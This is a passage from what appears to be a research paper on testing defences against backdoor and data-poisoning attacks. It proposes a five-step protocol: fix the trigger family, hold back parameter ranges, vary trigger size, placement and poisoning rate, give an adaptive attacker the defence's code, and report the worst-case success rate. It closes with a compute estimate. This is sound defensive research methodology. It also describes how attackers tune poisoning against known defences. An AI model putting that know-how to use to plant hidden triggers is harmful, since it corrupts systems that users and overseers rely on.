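These problems suggest a stricter way to test a defence that relies on knowing the attack family:

1. **Fix the family before the experiments.** Write down the form of the trigger, the range of each parameter and the largest number of poisoned examples. State whether the attacker controls the data, the weights or the architecture.
2. **Hold back part of each range.** Tune the defence on some parameter values and test it on others. For timing shifts of 1 to 8 steps, for example, tune on shifts of 2 to 5 and test on 1, 6, 7 and 8. Holding back random values from the middle of the range is too easy, because they resemble the ones used for tuning.
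3. **Vary every parameter.** Change the trigger's size, place and strength, the target label and the poisoning rate one at a time, then try the most damaging values together. Repeat each test with several random seeds. Train a matching model without the defence each time, to check that the attack works at all.
4. **Let the attacker respond.** Give the attacker the defence's code and settings, but not the random numbers it will use. The attacker should tune the attack against the whole defended training process and not just one surrogate. If the defender then adapts as well, report who moved last.
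5. **Report the worst case.** Give the highest attack success rate found inside the family, together with clean accuracy, running time and the amount of trusted data required. Include the defence's effect on a model that nobody attacked. List combined families and attacks from outside the family separately, so that users can see where the protection ends.

The worst case can be much worse than the average. If an attack succeeds 1 per cent of the time at nine parameter settings and 90 per cent at the tenth, the average is 9.9 per cent, but an attacker who knows the defence will use the tenth setting and succeed 90 per cent of the time.

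The procedure needs 400 training runs to cover five patch sizes, four positions, four poisoning rates and five seeds, or 800 with the undefended controls. The successful experiments by Abad and colleagues averaged about an hour and a half each, so 800 runs of that length would take about 50 days on one machine, not counting the attacker's response. Researchers could save time by testing a few widely spaced settings first, then spending most of their runs near the ones where the defence does worst, which is also where an attacker who knows the defence would look.
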